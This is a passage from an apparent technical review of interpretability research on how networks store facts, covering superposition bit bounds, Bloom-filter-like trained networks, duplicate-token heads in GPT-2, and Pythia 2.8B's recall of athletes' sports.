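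Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the related task of computing, for every pair of inputs, whether both are active. Theoretical designs for this task already existed, including the voting scheme with m^(2/3) neurons, but training again produced something different, a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output.

### Neurons and bits

A neuron's capacity is limited by the precision of its weights. The subtractive network can recognise any number of athletes with two neurons, but its weights store the names and need more precision as the list grows. With 1,024 athletes, the first names need 1,024 different scores, and each score takes 10 bits to specify. In the additive network, every weight is 0 or 1 however long the list is, but with 1,024 athletes each name needs a 10-bit code, spread over 20 neurons.

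| For 1,024 athletes | Additive | Subtractive |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 | 2 |
| Weights from names to neurons | 40,960 | 4,096 |
| Size of each weight | 0 or 1 | Up to 1,024, positive or negative |
| Information per name | 10 bits | 10 bits |

Half the weights in each network add no information. Ten of the additive network's neurons repeat the other ten with 0s and 1s exchanged, and the subtractive network's second neuron repeats the first with the signs reversed. The remaining weights in each network hold 10 bits for each of 2,048 names, or 20,480 bits in total. Using fewer neurons also makes the subtractive network fragile, because a 0.1% error in its largest weights is as big as the gap between two neighbouring scores.

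There are 1,024! ways to match 1,024 first names with 1,024 last names, so singling out one of them takes about 8,800 bits, or 8.6 bits per athlete. Any network that makes no mistakes has to hold at least that much information in its weights, regardless of how many neurons it has. Both designs could get close to this minimum by numbering the first names in alphabetical order, because only the codes of the last names would then carry information, at 10 bits per athlete.

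*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives more general lower bounds. To compute F features, a network needs at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons and F log F parameters. For a million features, with logarithms to base 2, these expressions come to about 4,500 and 20 million. A network can thus have far fewer neurons than features, but not far fewer parameters than features.

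Counting bits also lets us compare trained networks with hand-built ones. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a network that memorises a random label, 0 or 1, for every pair of tokens. Because the labels are random, each one is one bit of information, and the network can't exploit patterns such as matching names. Over a reasonable range of sizes, the trained network learned about 2 bits per parameter, with its solution spread across all the neurons. The best hand-built design reached 1.58 bits per parameter, so part of what training achieved remains unexplained.

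### A network that computes a union

The second experiment concerns the last step of a language model, which turns a vector of d numbers into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. When the vocabulary is larger than d, the model can't produce every possible probability distribution, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. Basri and Jacobs (2026) argue in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that a model can still give accurate probabilities for the few most likely tokens.

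Their proof constructs a suitable vector by inverting a matrix that differs for every set of tokens. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, finds it implausible that trained networks do this, and trained a small network to see what it would do instead. The network has one ReLU layer and a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input. Each training example is a random set of tokens, whose vectors are multiplied by random positive numbers and added together. The network must give equal probability to every token in the set and zero to all others.

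Gibson also describes a set of weights that solves the task by construction. Each token has a random binary code, which consists of a fixed number of positions in the vector. Suppose there are 12 positions and each code uses three of them:

- cat: 1, 4, 9
- dog: 2, 4, 11
- fish: 2, 9, 11
- bird: 1, 2, 7

If the input is 1.5 times "cat" plus 2 times "dog", positions 1 and 9 contain 1.5, positions 2 and 11 contain 2, and position 4, which the two codes share, contains 3.5. The other positions contain 0. The ReLU layer computes x − ReLU(x − 1), which reduces every value above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector now has a 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11, the union of the two codes, and no longer depends on the multipliers. Clarkson and colleagues capped values at 1 in the same way to turn a sum of binary vectors into a Bloom filter.

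The output layer counts how many of each token's positions are in the union. "Cat" and "dog" both score 3 and "bird" scores 2. If the output weights multiply these scores by 10, the softmax makes "bird" about 22,000 times less likely than "cat". A token in the input always gets the full score, so there are no false negatives. But "fish" is a false positive. It also scores 3, because it shares position 9 with "cat" and positions 2 and 11 with "dog", so "cat", "dog" and "fish" each get a probability of one third.

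### Evidence from the trained network

The trained weights look much like this construction. The input weights, which connect tokens to hidden neurons, fall into two groups of values, so each token has in effect a binary code, and the codes look random. The output weights, which connect hidden neurons to token scores, also fall into two groups. The strongly negative output weights are in exactly the same places as the strongly positive input weights. The cap requires this because a neuron that detects an excess at one position has to lower the score of every token whose code includes that position.

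The activations also fit this account. Before the ReLU layer, the values at positions in the union form clusters, which seem to correspond to the number of codes that overlap there. After the layer, they lie in a narrow range. In every input Gibson tried, the values at positions outside the union were clearly separate from those inside, though this does not prove that they always are.

On most random sets, the network gave nearly all the probability to the correct tokens, in nearly equal shares. On a few sets it gave them less, with a clear gap between the two groups of results. In one of these failures, only one incorrect token received the same share as the correct ones, and the union of the correct tokens' codes covered its whole code. The union covered all but one position of several other tokens' codes, and those tokens received smaller probabilities, similar to one another. The network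 could also handle sets larger than any in its training data.

False positives are most likely when the union is large. Two codes of three positions cover six positions if they are disjoint but only five if they share one, so overlap among the codes of the tokens in an input reduces errors. Gibson notes that this reverses the usual intuition that overlap between features causes interference. The reversal applies only to tokens in the same input, since a token outside the set is more likely to be mistaken for a member the more its code overlaps with theirs.

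Gibson's account of the mechanism is incomplete. An estimate from the trained weights correctly predicts that a token with one position missing scores clearly below a token with none missing, which explains why false positives are rare. But the same estimate also predicts larger differences among the correct tokens than the network shows, so something outside the construction must be evening out their probabilities. Gibson is satisfied that the network implements a Bloom filter but leaves open whether anyone can prove it, and whether the learned codes are as dense as the theory of Bloom filters recommends.

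### The claimed advantage in width

Gibson argues that this method needs far less width than ordinary superposition, in which tokens have dense, almost perpendicular directions. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, the input contains 10 of them, and each code takes 14 of 200 positions. The 10 codes together cover about 52% of the positions, and the Bloom formula gives an expected 0.95 false positives per input. With 400 positions and codes of 28, the coverage is still 52%, but each false positive now requires 28 accidental matches instead of 14. Doubling the width therefore lowers the expected number of false positives by a factor of about 10,000, to 0.00009.

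With random dense directions, every token in the input adds some interference to each score, and the mean square of that interference falls only in inverse proportion to the width. Reducing it 10,000-fold would take about 10,000 times the width. The width needed grows as a power of the required accuracy in ordinary superposition, but only with its logarithm in the Bloom construction.

Ordinary superposition has a small error on every input, whereas the Bloom construction is exact on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. The small errors matter in this task because the network must multiply its scores by a large number to suppress the wrong tokens, which also magnifies any differences among the right ones. If the task were only to identify the right tokens, dense directions would do much better than the comparison suggests, because a readout with a threshold can ignore small errors. The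 scaling comes from analysing the construction, not from measuring trained networks of several widths.

The original network was trained to spread probability evenly, whereas real next-word probabilities are rarely equal. Gibson argues that a network can first separate the likely tokens from the rest and then adjust their relative probabilities. When Gibson trained a network to produce unequal probabilities, its hidden layer was identical to the original network's. This makes it less puzzling that a model like GPT-2 can predict accurately from a vector much shorter than its vocabulary. But Gibson says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

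Even if they did, that would not explain how they store facts. The weights hold a code for each token in the vocabulary, but the filter itself, the union of the input tokens' codes, is in the activations. The network builds a new filter for every input, so the filter's load is the number of tokens in that input, however many the network has learned to represent. In the 1969 matrix and the athlete network, by contrast, the weights record which things belong together. Nothing in Gibson's weights links "cat" with "dog", because the training sets were random and there was no association to learn.

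## Attention heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated tokens

Gibson's network held its filter in the activations and built a new one for every input. In February 2026 Balogh reported a similar memory in real language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2. A few of their attention heads respond when a token has already appeared in the text, and one head's errors follow the Bloom filter formula. The stored set is the tokens read so far, and the query is the current token.

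An attention head computes a query vector from the current token, compares it with a key vector for every token so far, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, sums the results, and adds the total to the residual stream. Balogh measured the weights, which are called the head's attention to each token.

### Finding the heads

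Balogh used 100 sentence triplets. In each triplet, one sentence repeats a word such as "doctor", one has an unrelated word in place of the repeat, and one has a synonym such as "physician". Selectivity is a head's average attention to an earlier word when the current word repeats it, divided by its average attention when there is no repeat. The miss rate is the share of repeats that the head fails to respond to, which corresponds to a Bloom filter's false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of new words that it treats as repeats.

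Four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small stood out: L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0. (L1H11 is head 11 in layer 1, counting from 0.) Balogh also ran them on 761 passages from Wikipedia with about 36,000 repeats. L0H5 had a selectivity of 54, L0H1 of 49 and L1H11 of 23, while comparison heads from the same layers averaged 0.6. All three had a miss rate of 0.0%.

Researchers already knew about some of these heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes "duplicate-token heads" in GPT-2 small, including L0H1, which attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* separates the effects of position and content on attention, and finds that heads 1 and 5 of the first layer (L0H1 and L0H5) attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. So the evidence that these two heads detect repeats doesn't come from Balogh alone, but Balogh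 adds a claim about the kind of memory involved.

### False positives and the number of distinct tokens

A Bloom filter gives more false positives as it fills up. To look for this in GPT-2's attention heads, Balogh kept the text at 200 tokens and varied how many of them were distinct. L1H11's false positive rate was 62.7% with 5 distinct tokens and 100% with 50. The rates for L0H1 and L0H5 stayed at or below 4% up to 180 distinct tokens.

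The length had to be fixed because it had distorted an earlier test, in which texts with more distinct tokens were also longer. In that test, L3H0 looked like the best Bloom filter of the four heads. The formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its errors (R² = 0.99) and gave it a capacity of 52 or 59 bits, depending on which processor ran the model. That seemed plausible for a head whose keys have 64 entries. Balogh then held the length constant, found that the curve was an effect of text length, and reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends broadly to everything earlier in the text.

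The status of L3H0 is still unclear. Balogh ranks it 50th of the 144 heads for attention to duplicates, but *Interpretability in the Wild* places it among the top three on repeated sequences of random tokens. Either way, a close fit to the Bloom formula was not enough to identify a Bloom filter.

The same caution applies to L1H11, whose fit has an R² of 1.0. Balogh fitted two parameters to five data points, and got a capacity m of about 5 bits and a number of hash functions k of about 0.86. A filter must have a whole number of hash functions, so this value of k has no literal meaning. The formula is also an approximation for large arrays, so it is less accurate at 5 bits. With one hash function and 5 items, it gives a false positive rate of 63%, whereas the exact rate is 67%.

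Most of the curve is also nearly flat. The fitted formula already predicts 97% false positives at 20 distinct tokens, so measurements beyond that point do little to determine the shape of the rise. Many other curves that climb quickly to 100% would fit about as well.

### Confusion between similar words

Balogh then tested which new words cause false positives, defined as attention above 0.1. The test used 100 target words in sentences such as "The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed". Balogh replaced the second "chapter" with words chosen by their cosine similarity to "chapter", which is the dot product of the two words' vectors when both have length 1. "Sections" has a similarity of 0.9 to "chapter", "trilogy" 0.5 and "sulfur" 0.1.

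At a similarity of 0.9, the false positive rate was 37% for L0H5, 58% for L0H1 and 85% for L1H11. At 0.4, it was zero for the first-layer heads and 1% for L1H11. Synonyms, which typically have a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5, triggered L1H11 15% of the time and never triggered L0H5.

An ordinary hash function would not produce this pattern, because it gives "sections" and "sulfur" equally unrelated addresses. Balogh proposes that the heads use locality-sensitive hashing, which *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023) describes as hashing designed to make similar items collide. A simple version for strings of 0s and 1s picks a few positions at random and uses the bits there as the address. With three positions, two strings that differ in a tenth of their bits get the same address about 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with 12.5% (0.5³) for strings that differ in half of their bits.

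*Distance-Sensitive Bloom Filters* (Kirsch and Mitzenmacher, 2006) uses locality-sensitive hash functions to build a filter that tests whether an item is close to any member of a set. A close item may miss some of the member's addresses, so the filter accepts an item if enough of its bits are 1. It can therefore reject close items as well as accept far ones. Suppose the set has 1,000 strings, "close" means differing in at most 10% of bits and "far" means at least 40%. Each hash function then reads 21 positions in the string. The probability of finding a 1 at a given address is at least 11% for a close string and at most 2.2% for a far one. If the filter uses 32 hash functions and accepts a string that finds at least two 1s, it misses up to 12% of close strings and accepts up to 16% of far ones. It also takes 67,000 bits per string, so it saves memory only if the strings are longer than that.

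The false negatives arise because locality-sensitive hashing makes a collision between close items likely but doesn't guarantee it. Goswami, Pagh and colleagues (2016), in *Distance Sensitive Bloom Filters Without False Negatives*, designed filters that avoid them and proved that the memory these filters need per item grows with the distance that counts as close. But an exact copy always gets the same addresses as the original, so even Kirsch and Mitzenmacher's filter never misses one. The heads' zero miss rate for exact repeats is therefore compatible with either an ordinary Bloom filter or a distance-sensitive one.

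A distance-sensitive Bloom filter of fixed size would still fill up as more items were stored. In Kirsch and Mitzenmacher's analysis, the bound on the chance that a far item hashes to a bit already set to 1 grows in proportion to the number of stored items. So locality-sensitive hashing could explain why similar words get confused, but not why L0H1 and L0H5 make so few errors with 180 distinct tokens.

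The similarity test is also hard to reconcile with the 5-bit estimate for L1H11. In the "chapter" sentence, six distinct tokens come before the test word, and the fitted formula then predicts a false-positive rate of about 68% for any new word. L1H11's observed rate was 1% for words with a similarity of 0.4. The two tests may measure different things, such as attention to one particular word and attention to any earlier word. Even so, 5 bits can't be a general property of the head.

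### A separate entry for every token

A simpler explanation follows from how attention works, though it is an inference and not one of Balogh's results. A Bloom filter stores all its items in one fixed-size array. An attention head keeps a separate key and value for every token so far. Its memory therefore grows with the text, and the limit for a fixed-size array need not apply.

Balogh compares L0H1 and L0H5 with a Bloom filter of 64 bits, one for each entry in a key, and finds that the heads exceed the filter's capacity. With 180 items, such a filter would have a false-positive rate of at least 94%, and lowering the rate to 4% would take about 1,200 bits. But after 180 tokens, a head in GPT-2 small has stored 180 keys of 64 numbers each, or 11,520 numbers, and as many again for the values. This storage becomes a practical burden in larger models. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026)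 reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B needs 327,680 bytes per token across all its layers, or 42 GB for 128,000 tokens.

The number 64 limits how finely a head can tell tokens apart, not how many it can hold. This is easy to see in the variant of attention proposed in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026), which turns every query and key into a string of bits and retrieves the value of the latest key that matches the query exactly, or zeros if none does. With 64 bits there are 2^64 possible keys, and a program can store the entries in an ordinary hash table that grows as new keys occur. A false positive requires two different tokens to have identical keys. GPT-2's attention, by contrast, can't return "no match", because its weights always add up to 1. Balogh had to choose a threshold to turn them into a yes or no.

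Locality-sensitive hashing is useful when comparing a query with every stored item would take too long. Attention makes all of those comparisons anyway, using dot products that are larger for more similar vectors, so it would confuse similar words even if it did no hashing.

Separate comparisons can also reproduce the curve for L1H11. Suppose the head stores every token perfectly but matches loosely, so that each distinct earlier token has an 18% chance of being mistaken for the current one. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one false match among n tokens is 1 − 0.82^n. This ignores the competition between tokens for attention, but it gives almost the same numbers as the fitted Bloom formula:

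| Distinct tokens | Bloom formula, m = 5 and k = 0.86 | Separate comparisons, 18% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 63% |
| 10 | 84% | 86% |
| 20 | 97% | 98% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

An 18% chance per comparison is at least as hard to reconcile with the 1% in the similarity test as the 5-bit filter is. But the table shows that the rise in errors is not evidence for a shared array, because a head with unlimited storage could also produce it.

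Some other language models do have a fixed memory limit because they compress the text into a state of constant size. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proved that a model can recall only a bounded number of pairs if neither its state nor its work per token grows with the text. Brösamle trained small models to read a list of token pairs and then supply the partner of each token. Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-state model, failed once the list became too long, while models with ordinary attention could still recall large numbers of pairs. Limits like those of a Bloom filter are more plausible in a fixed-state model than in GPT-2.

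### What the heads pass on

A duplicate-token head indicates both that a token has appeared before and where, whereas a Bloom filter only returns yes or no. *Interpretability in the Wild* studies sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads help later heads avoid "John", as do induction heads, which detect repeats in a different way.

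The researchers replaced the outputs of both groups with outputs from other sentences. When the position information was wrong, the model's preference for the correct name fell at least 88% as much as it did when they replaced the later heads' outputs directly. When the repeated name was different but in the same position, the effect was less than 8% of the drop from direct replacement. The later heads evidently rely on the position of the first "John", which a Bloom filter doesn't store.

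L0H1 also seems to favour recent tokens, whereas an ordinary Bloom filter retains old and new items equally well. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* classifies L0H1 as a head that detects only nearby duplicates, and L0H5 as one that detects them almost uniformly across the text. However, Balogh found that L0H1 missed no repeats in passages of up to 256 tokens, so its range may depend on the threshold.

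The heads also do more than detect repeats. Balogh replaced the outputs of all four original candidates with their averages and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeated words and by 13.0% on sentences without them. Setting the outputs to zero instead raised perplexity by 14.3% on sentences with repeats and made no clear difference on the others, but Balogh considers using averages more reliable.

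### The current text and facts in the weights

L0H5 could detect that "Jordan" occurs twice in a paragraph even if the model had no information about Jordan's sport. The head's weights determine which tokens count as a match, but the tokens it compares are in the activations. The number of distinct tokens at which L1H11 starts to fail therefore doesn't measure how many facts an MLP layer can hold. Balogh also suggests monitoring false positives in these heads as a sign of hallucination, but a false positive would mean that a head wrongly treated a word as already present in the text, not that the model invented a fact about the world.

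Balogh found similar heads in all four models tested: three in GPT-2 small, three in GPT-2 medium, 27 in GPT-2 large and four in Pythia-160M. The largest model, GPT-2 large, has 708 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. The study has a single author, and its evidence comes from attention patterns, not from an analysis of the matrices that produce the queries and keys. *Interpretability in the Wild* had already proposed examining those matrices to test whether they act as a "collision detector", and Balogh leaves that analysis to future work.

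## How Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports

Balogh's heads work only on the current text, but a model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" has to recall the fact from its weights. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain neuron by neuron how the language model Pythia 2.8B does this. They tested whether its MLP layers hash an athlete's name before looking up the sport. The tests ruled out both pure hashing and the simplest explanation without hashing, but the researchers could not fully explain how the layers work.

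### Isolating the lookup

The Google DeepMind team began each prompt with a fact about a golfer, Tiger Woods, and then asked about an athlete who plays baseball, basketball or American football. The golf example shows that the answer should be a sport without favouring any of the three. From several thousand athletes, the team kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Some of these may have been lucky guesses. A model that picked one of the three sports at random would be right for about a third of the athletes it didn't know, although the 50% requirement makes such cases less likely.

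The team then disabled parts of the model to find out which ones the task needs. One method was to replace a component's output with its average over many athletes, which removes any information about the athlete in question. Three stages remained:

- Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name to the position of the last name, where the vector becomes roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan".
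- MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector that reveals the sport.
- Attention heads in later layers, above all L16H20, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The last stage is linear, so each sport's score is a weighted sum of the entries in the athlete's vector. When the team replaced this stage with three sets of weights taken from L16H20, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Accuracy fell to 85% when they removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards, and stopped after layer 6. For names of exactly two tokens, the team also reduced the first stage to a sum of two vectors. This left a sub-network of five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. Google DeepMind reports that it is 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes.

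The model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Given only a name, the early layers produced a vector from which the team could read the sport, with a small loss of accuracy. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied later heads in the same model and found that some of them pass on "basketball" even for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads respond to the words "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the subject is. The right answer scores highest because both kinds of head raise its score. In associative memory terms, the key in the early layers is therefore the name alone, and the relation matters mainly at the readout.

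The experiment covers 1,500 athletes and 50,000 neurons, so it does not itself show a network storing more facts than it has neurons. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, but they expect Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts in total, and the same neurons have to store all of them.

### Why a linear lookup fails

The sum of two name vectors is an awkward key. Suppose a neuron should fire for basketball players. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Because its input is the first-name vector plus the last-name vector, the total is a score for the first name plus a score for the last name. Now suppose it should fire for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, but not for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". Writing s for the total, we have

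s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

because each side adds up the same four scores. If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. For example, let Michael and Duncan score 1 each, Tim and Jordan 2 each, and let the threshold be 2.5. The two real players both reach 3 and "Michael Duncan" only 2, but "Tim Jordan" reaches 4. No other choice of scores avoids the problem, and a linear readout applied directly to the sum has the same limitation.

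In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call this the parallelogram constraint and apply it to arithmetic. A neuron that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5, must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and the answer. For names, a network can combine several neurons, as the small network for eight athletes did, or transform the sum into a better key before looking anything up.

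### One-step lookup and hashing

Google DeepMind tested one hypothesis of each kind. Detokenization means merging several tokens into one concept. Under the "single-step detokenization" hypothesis, individual neurons would recognise the full name and directly output what the model has stored about the person. Each neuron would act as an AND gate, active only when both parts of a name are present. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that can do this nearly as well. Each neuron would respond to many names, and each name would activate its own combination of neurons, as in the hand-built network for eight athletes.

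In the alternative, "hash and lookup", the first few MLP layers turn the sum into a code that is nearly at right angles to the code of every other name, even one that shares a token. Michael Jordan's code has no more in common with Michael Duncan's than with Babe Ruth's. Later layers look up the sport from the code. A basketball neuron whose input weights are the sum of all the basketball players' codes could then fire for both real players without firing for either mixture. This is an outer-product memory whose keys are hashed first.

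In its pure form, this hypothesis puts all the facts in the lookup layers. The hashing layers would treat famous and unknown names alike, and even an MLP with random weights should hash fairly well, since it only has to overwhelm the existing structure. Different facts about Jordan could also depend on different neurons, such as one for basketball and another for Chicago teams. The researchers stated both hypotheses in a strong form so that tests could refute them, and did not expect either to be exactly true.

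### Tests of one-step lookup

If every important neuron worked directly from the name tokens, none of the five MLP layers would depend on another's output. The Google DeepMind team tested this by cutting the connections between pairs of layers. They replaced the earlier layer's output with an average in the later layer's input, but left the earlier layer's direct contribution to the sport readout intact. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when they cut connections from layer 2. This suggests that later layers use an intermediate result. But layer 2 might simply double the last name's vector every time, and later layers might depend on that doubling without using it as a step in the lookup.

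The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, because recognising the name is the same task each time. The team chose nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his sport, his college's state, his team, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron in the five layers with its average value, one at a time, and measured the change in the probability of each answer. For almost all of the 36 pairs of facts, the neurons' effects on one fact were barely correlated with their effects on the other. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covers only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is replaced, which would hide part of its effect.

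The remaining test asked where the AND is computed. For a neuron with activation a, the team defined its non-linear excess as

a(Michael Jordan) − a(Jordan with other first names) − a(Michael with other last names) + a(neither name)

If "Michael" adds 1 and "Jordan" adds 2, the four activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the excess is 0. For an AND gate, they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the excess is 1. For an OR gate, the excess is −1. The team measured the excess before and after the GELU in neurons that directly affect L16H20. A neuron that performed the AND by itself would gain all its excess from its own GELU. In the median case, the GELU accounted for only about 23%. Most of the excess was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have produced it.

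The researchers warn that this measurement is complicated and involved many subjective choices, though the result held when they varied those choices. Some neurons may also only amplify a sport that earlier layers have already identified, and these would fail the test under any hypothesis. Each of the three results might be reconciled with one-step lookup on its own, but together they make its strong form very unlikely. A weaker form remains possible, in which some neurons recognise full names but each outputs only a few of the facts.

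### Tests of hashing

If the early layers did pure hashing, their output would look random, and the sport would be unreadable until lookup began and then abruptly become readable. The Google DeepMind team trained a linear classifier on the vectors after each layer, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, so the early layers were not producing pure hash codes. It did increase markedly between layers 4 and 5, which suggests some specialisation.

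A hash function should also treat a famous name like any other string. To test this, the team combined the athletes' first and last names in every possible way, as in the small network's task, and compared the real athletes' names with the made-up ones. The MLP output vectors were longer for known names than for unknown ones. This difference appeared as early as layer 1, before the five layers of the sub-network. A few of the made-up names must belong to real people, but spot checks suggested that this had little effect. The early layers therefore hold some information about which names the model has learned, which pure hashing layers would not.

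The evidence for hashing is that the MLP layers partly break the sum structure of the names. If a layer preserved this structure, its outputs f would satisfy f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan). Nanda and colleagues scored each layer from 0%, where the equation holds exactly, to 100%, where no linear structure remains. Most MLP outputs scored 60% to 70%, with layer 2 slightly lower. The residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. The researchers also report that trained layers break the structure significantly more than randomly initialised layers do.

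That comparison is useful because a random layer is supposed to be a decent hash function. Training must have strengthened the scrambling, or added some other non-linear computation that has the same effect on this measure. The second possibility is hard to exclude, because any network that stores different sports for Michael Jordan and "Michael Duncan" must violate the equation somewhere, whether or not it has a separate hashing stage.

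The researchers therefore favour partial hashing, in which the early layers mostly scramble the name but also add some information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information. They had expected something like this because, even if a model began with pure hashing, further training would adjust the early layers to make the codes of known names more distinct. But partial hashing predicts much less than pure hashing, and they call it extremely hard to falsify. It is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden rise in readable information.

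### The baseball neuron

Most of the computation is spread over many neurons, but neuron 6045 in layer 5 is usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Google DeepMind reports a ROC AUC of 89.3%, which means that a random baseball player activates the neuron more than a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time.

The neuron also affects the answer. When the team replaced its activation with the average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, so the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the neuron to zero raised the loss to 0.559, a typical probability of 57%.

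A neuron like this might be part of the lookup, or it might only amplify a sport that earlier layers have already found. Its input and output weights point in partly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it does some amplification. The team then removed from its input weights the components along its output weights and along two directions that represent baseball at the readout. The AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron also uses other information about the athlete.

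Under ideal hashing, a lookup neuron for baseball could reach an AUC of about 95%. This estimate assumes that 500 of the athletes play baseball, that their codes are random vectors of length 1 with 2,560 entries (the width of Pythia's residual stream), and that the neuron's input weights are the sum of those codes. A baseball player's own code then contributes 1 to the total, and overlap with the other codes typically adds or subtracts about 0.44. The observed AUC of 89.3% is therefore compatible with a lookup neuron, but many other mechanisms could produce a similar figure.

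One experiment tried to distinguish lookup from amplification, but its result is compatible with both. For each athlete, the researchers removed the part of the vector that a combination of the other 1,500 or so athletes' vectors could reproduce. The baseball neuron still distinguished baseball players from the rest, with an AUC of about 60%, against 50% for chance. This would be evidence of lookup if the removal left only information unique to each athlete, but the researchers later realised that it may leave some shared information behind. If every baseball player's vector is a common "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise, 1,500 noisy examples don't fully capture the common direction, so some of it survives the removal.

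Outside the list of athletes, the neuron is less specific to baseball. It responds to baseball contexts in news articles, but in Wikipedia it also fires on "External" in the heading "External links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

### A hash function is not a hash table

Google DeepMind notes that its hashing stage corresponds to a hash function, which only scrambles keys, and that both stages together are closer to a hash table, which also stores values.

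Most of the tests concern the hash function. The loss of linear structure supports hashing, but the gradual appearance of the sport and the longer outputs for known names show that the hash isn't pure. The baseball neuron is the main direct evidence about the second stage. It responds to hundreds of players, so it is more like one column of a weight matrix than a slot with one entry. A literal hash table in a model could have addresses, slots and a step that compares a stored key with the name in the prompt, but the experiments found none of these.

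The study also doesn't test the predictions about errors. If the model used a good hash function, it should be no more likely to confuse an athlete with someone of a similar name than with anyone else. The team selected athletes whose sport the model already got right, which removed most of the errors needed to check this. They also didn't add facts to see whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses at a threshold. The sport readout does share one property with a retrieval structure. It picks the highest of three scores, so it assigns a sport to any name, including "Michael Duncan".

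*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Mamba, a fixed-state model like Gated DeltaNet, uses a different kind of hashing, with learned linear hash functions, to recall pairs given earlier in the text. The paper's theory predicts how large the state must be for a given vocabulary and number of pairs. Mamba holds those pairs in its activations, so the result does not concern facts stored in the weights. A linear function also preserves the equation for the four names, so it could not do what the early layers are supposed to do in Pythia.

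### Can memorisation be interpreted?

The researchers hoped to explain the five layers completely, and their failure led them to argue that a full explanation of the usual kind may not exist. Researchers usually try to explain a network by finding meaningful intermediate steps. An image classifier, for example, may detect edges before it identifies an object. Edges are useful because many pictures share them and they help determine the answer. Google DeepMind calls such shared properties macrofeatures, and calls a property specific to one example, such as being Michael Jordan, a microfeature.

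In a pure memorisation task, known cases don't help with new ones. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help much in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. Such a task has no macrofeatures that help to find the answer, since otherwise one could use them to generalise. The intermediate steps can therefore contain only irrelevant macrofeatures, such as having the first name George, or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures.

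One example of such a mixture is a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other numbers for other athletes. A list of its outputs for every athlete describes it exactly, and the network then adds up thousands of these lists. That description is correct but no simpler than the table of athletes and sports it is meant to explain. Nanda and colleagues also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and found them no easier to interpret than Pythia.

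The argument applies less strictly to athletes. Some last names are informative by themselves, and a name's cultural origin may correlate with a sport. The Google DeepMind team calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and accepts that the rules may have interpretable steps, even if the exceptions do not. It considers these rules far too weak to explain the model's accuracy.

A method can also be intelligible when its intermediate values are meaningless. A single cell of a Bloomier filter means nothing by itself, yet the filter's method is easy to state. A trained network might be organised in a similar way that nobody has found. The team acknowledges this and suggests one possibility, that each neuron weakly predicts the sport and the predictions add up to a reliable answer. But there are countless hypotheses of this type and no efficient way to search them. An explanation might also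 be of little practical use if none of the intermediate values meant anything.

Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend treating the early layers as a "multi-token embedding", a table that assigns a vector to a whole name, as an ordinary embedding table does to a single token. Researchers could then study what the vector contains and how later layers use it without explaining how the model computes it. In a later review, Nanda called the results fairly negative and recommended other methods, such as transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a larger set of rarely active features. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) takes the opposite approach and constructs layers designed to store facts.

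### Tests on newer models

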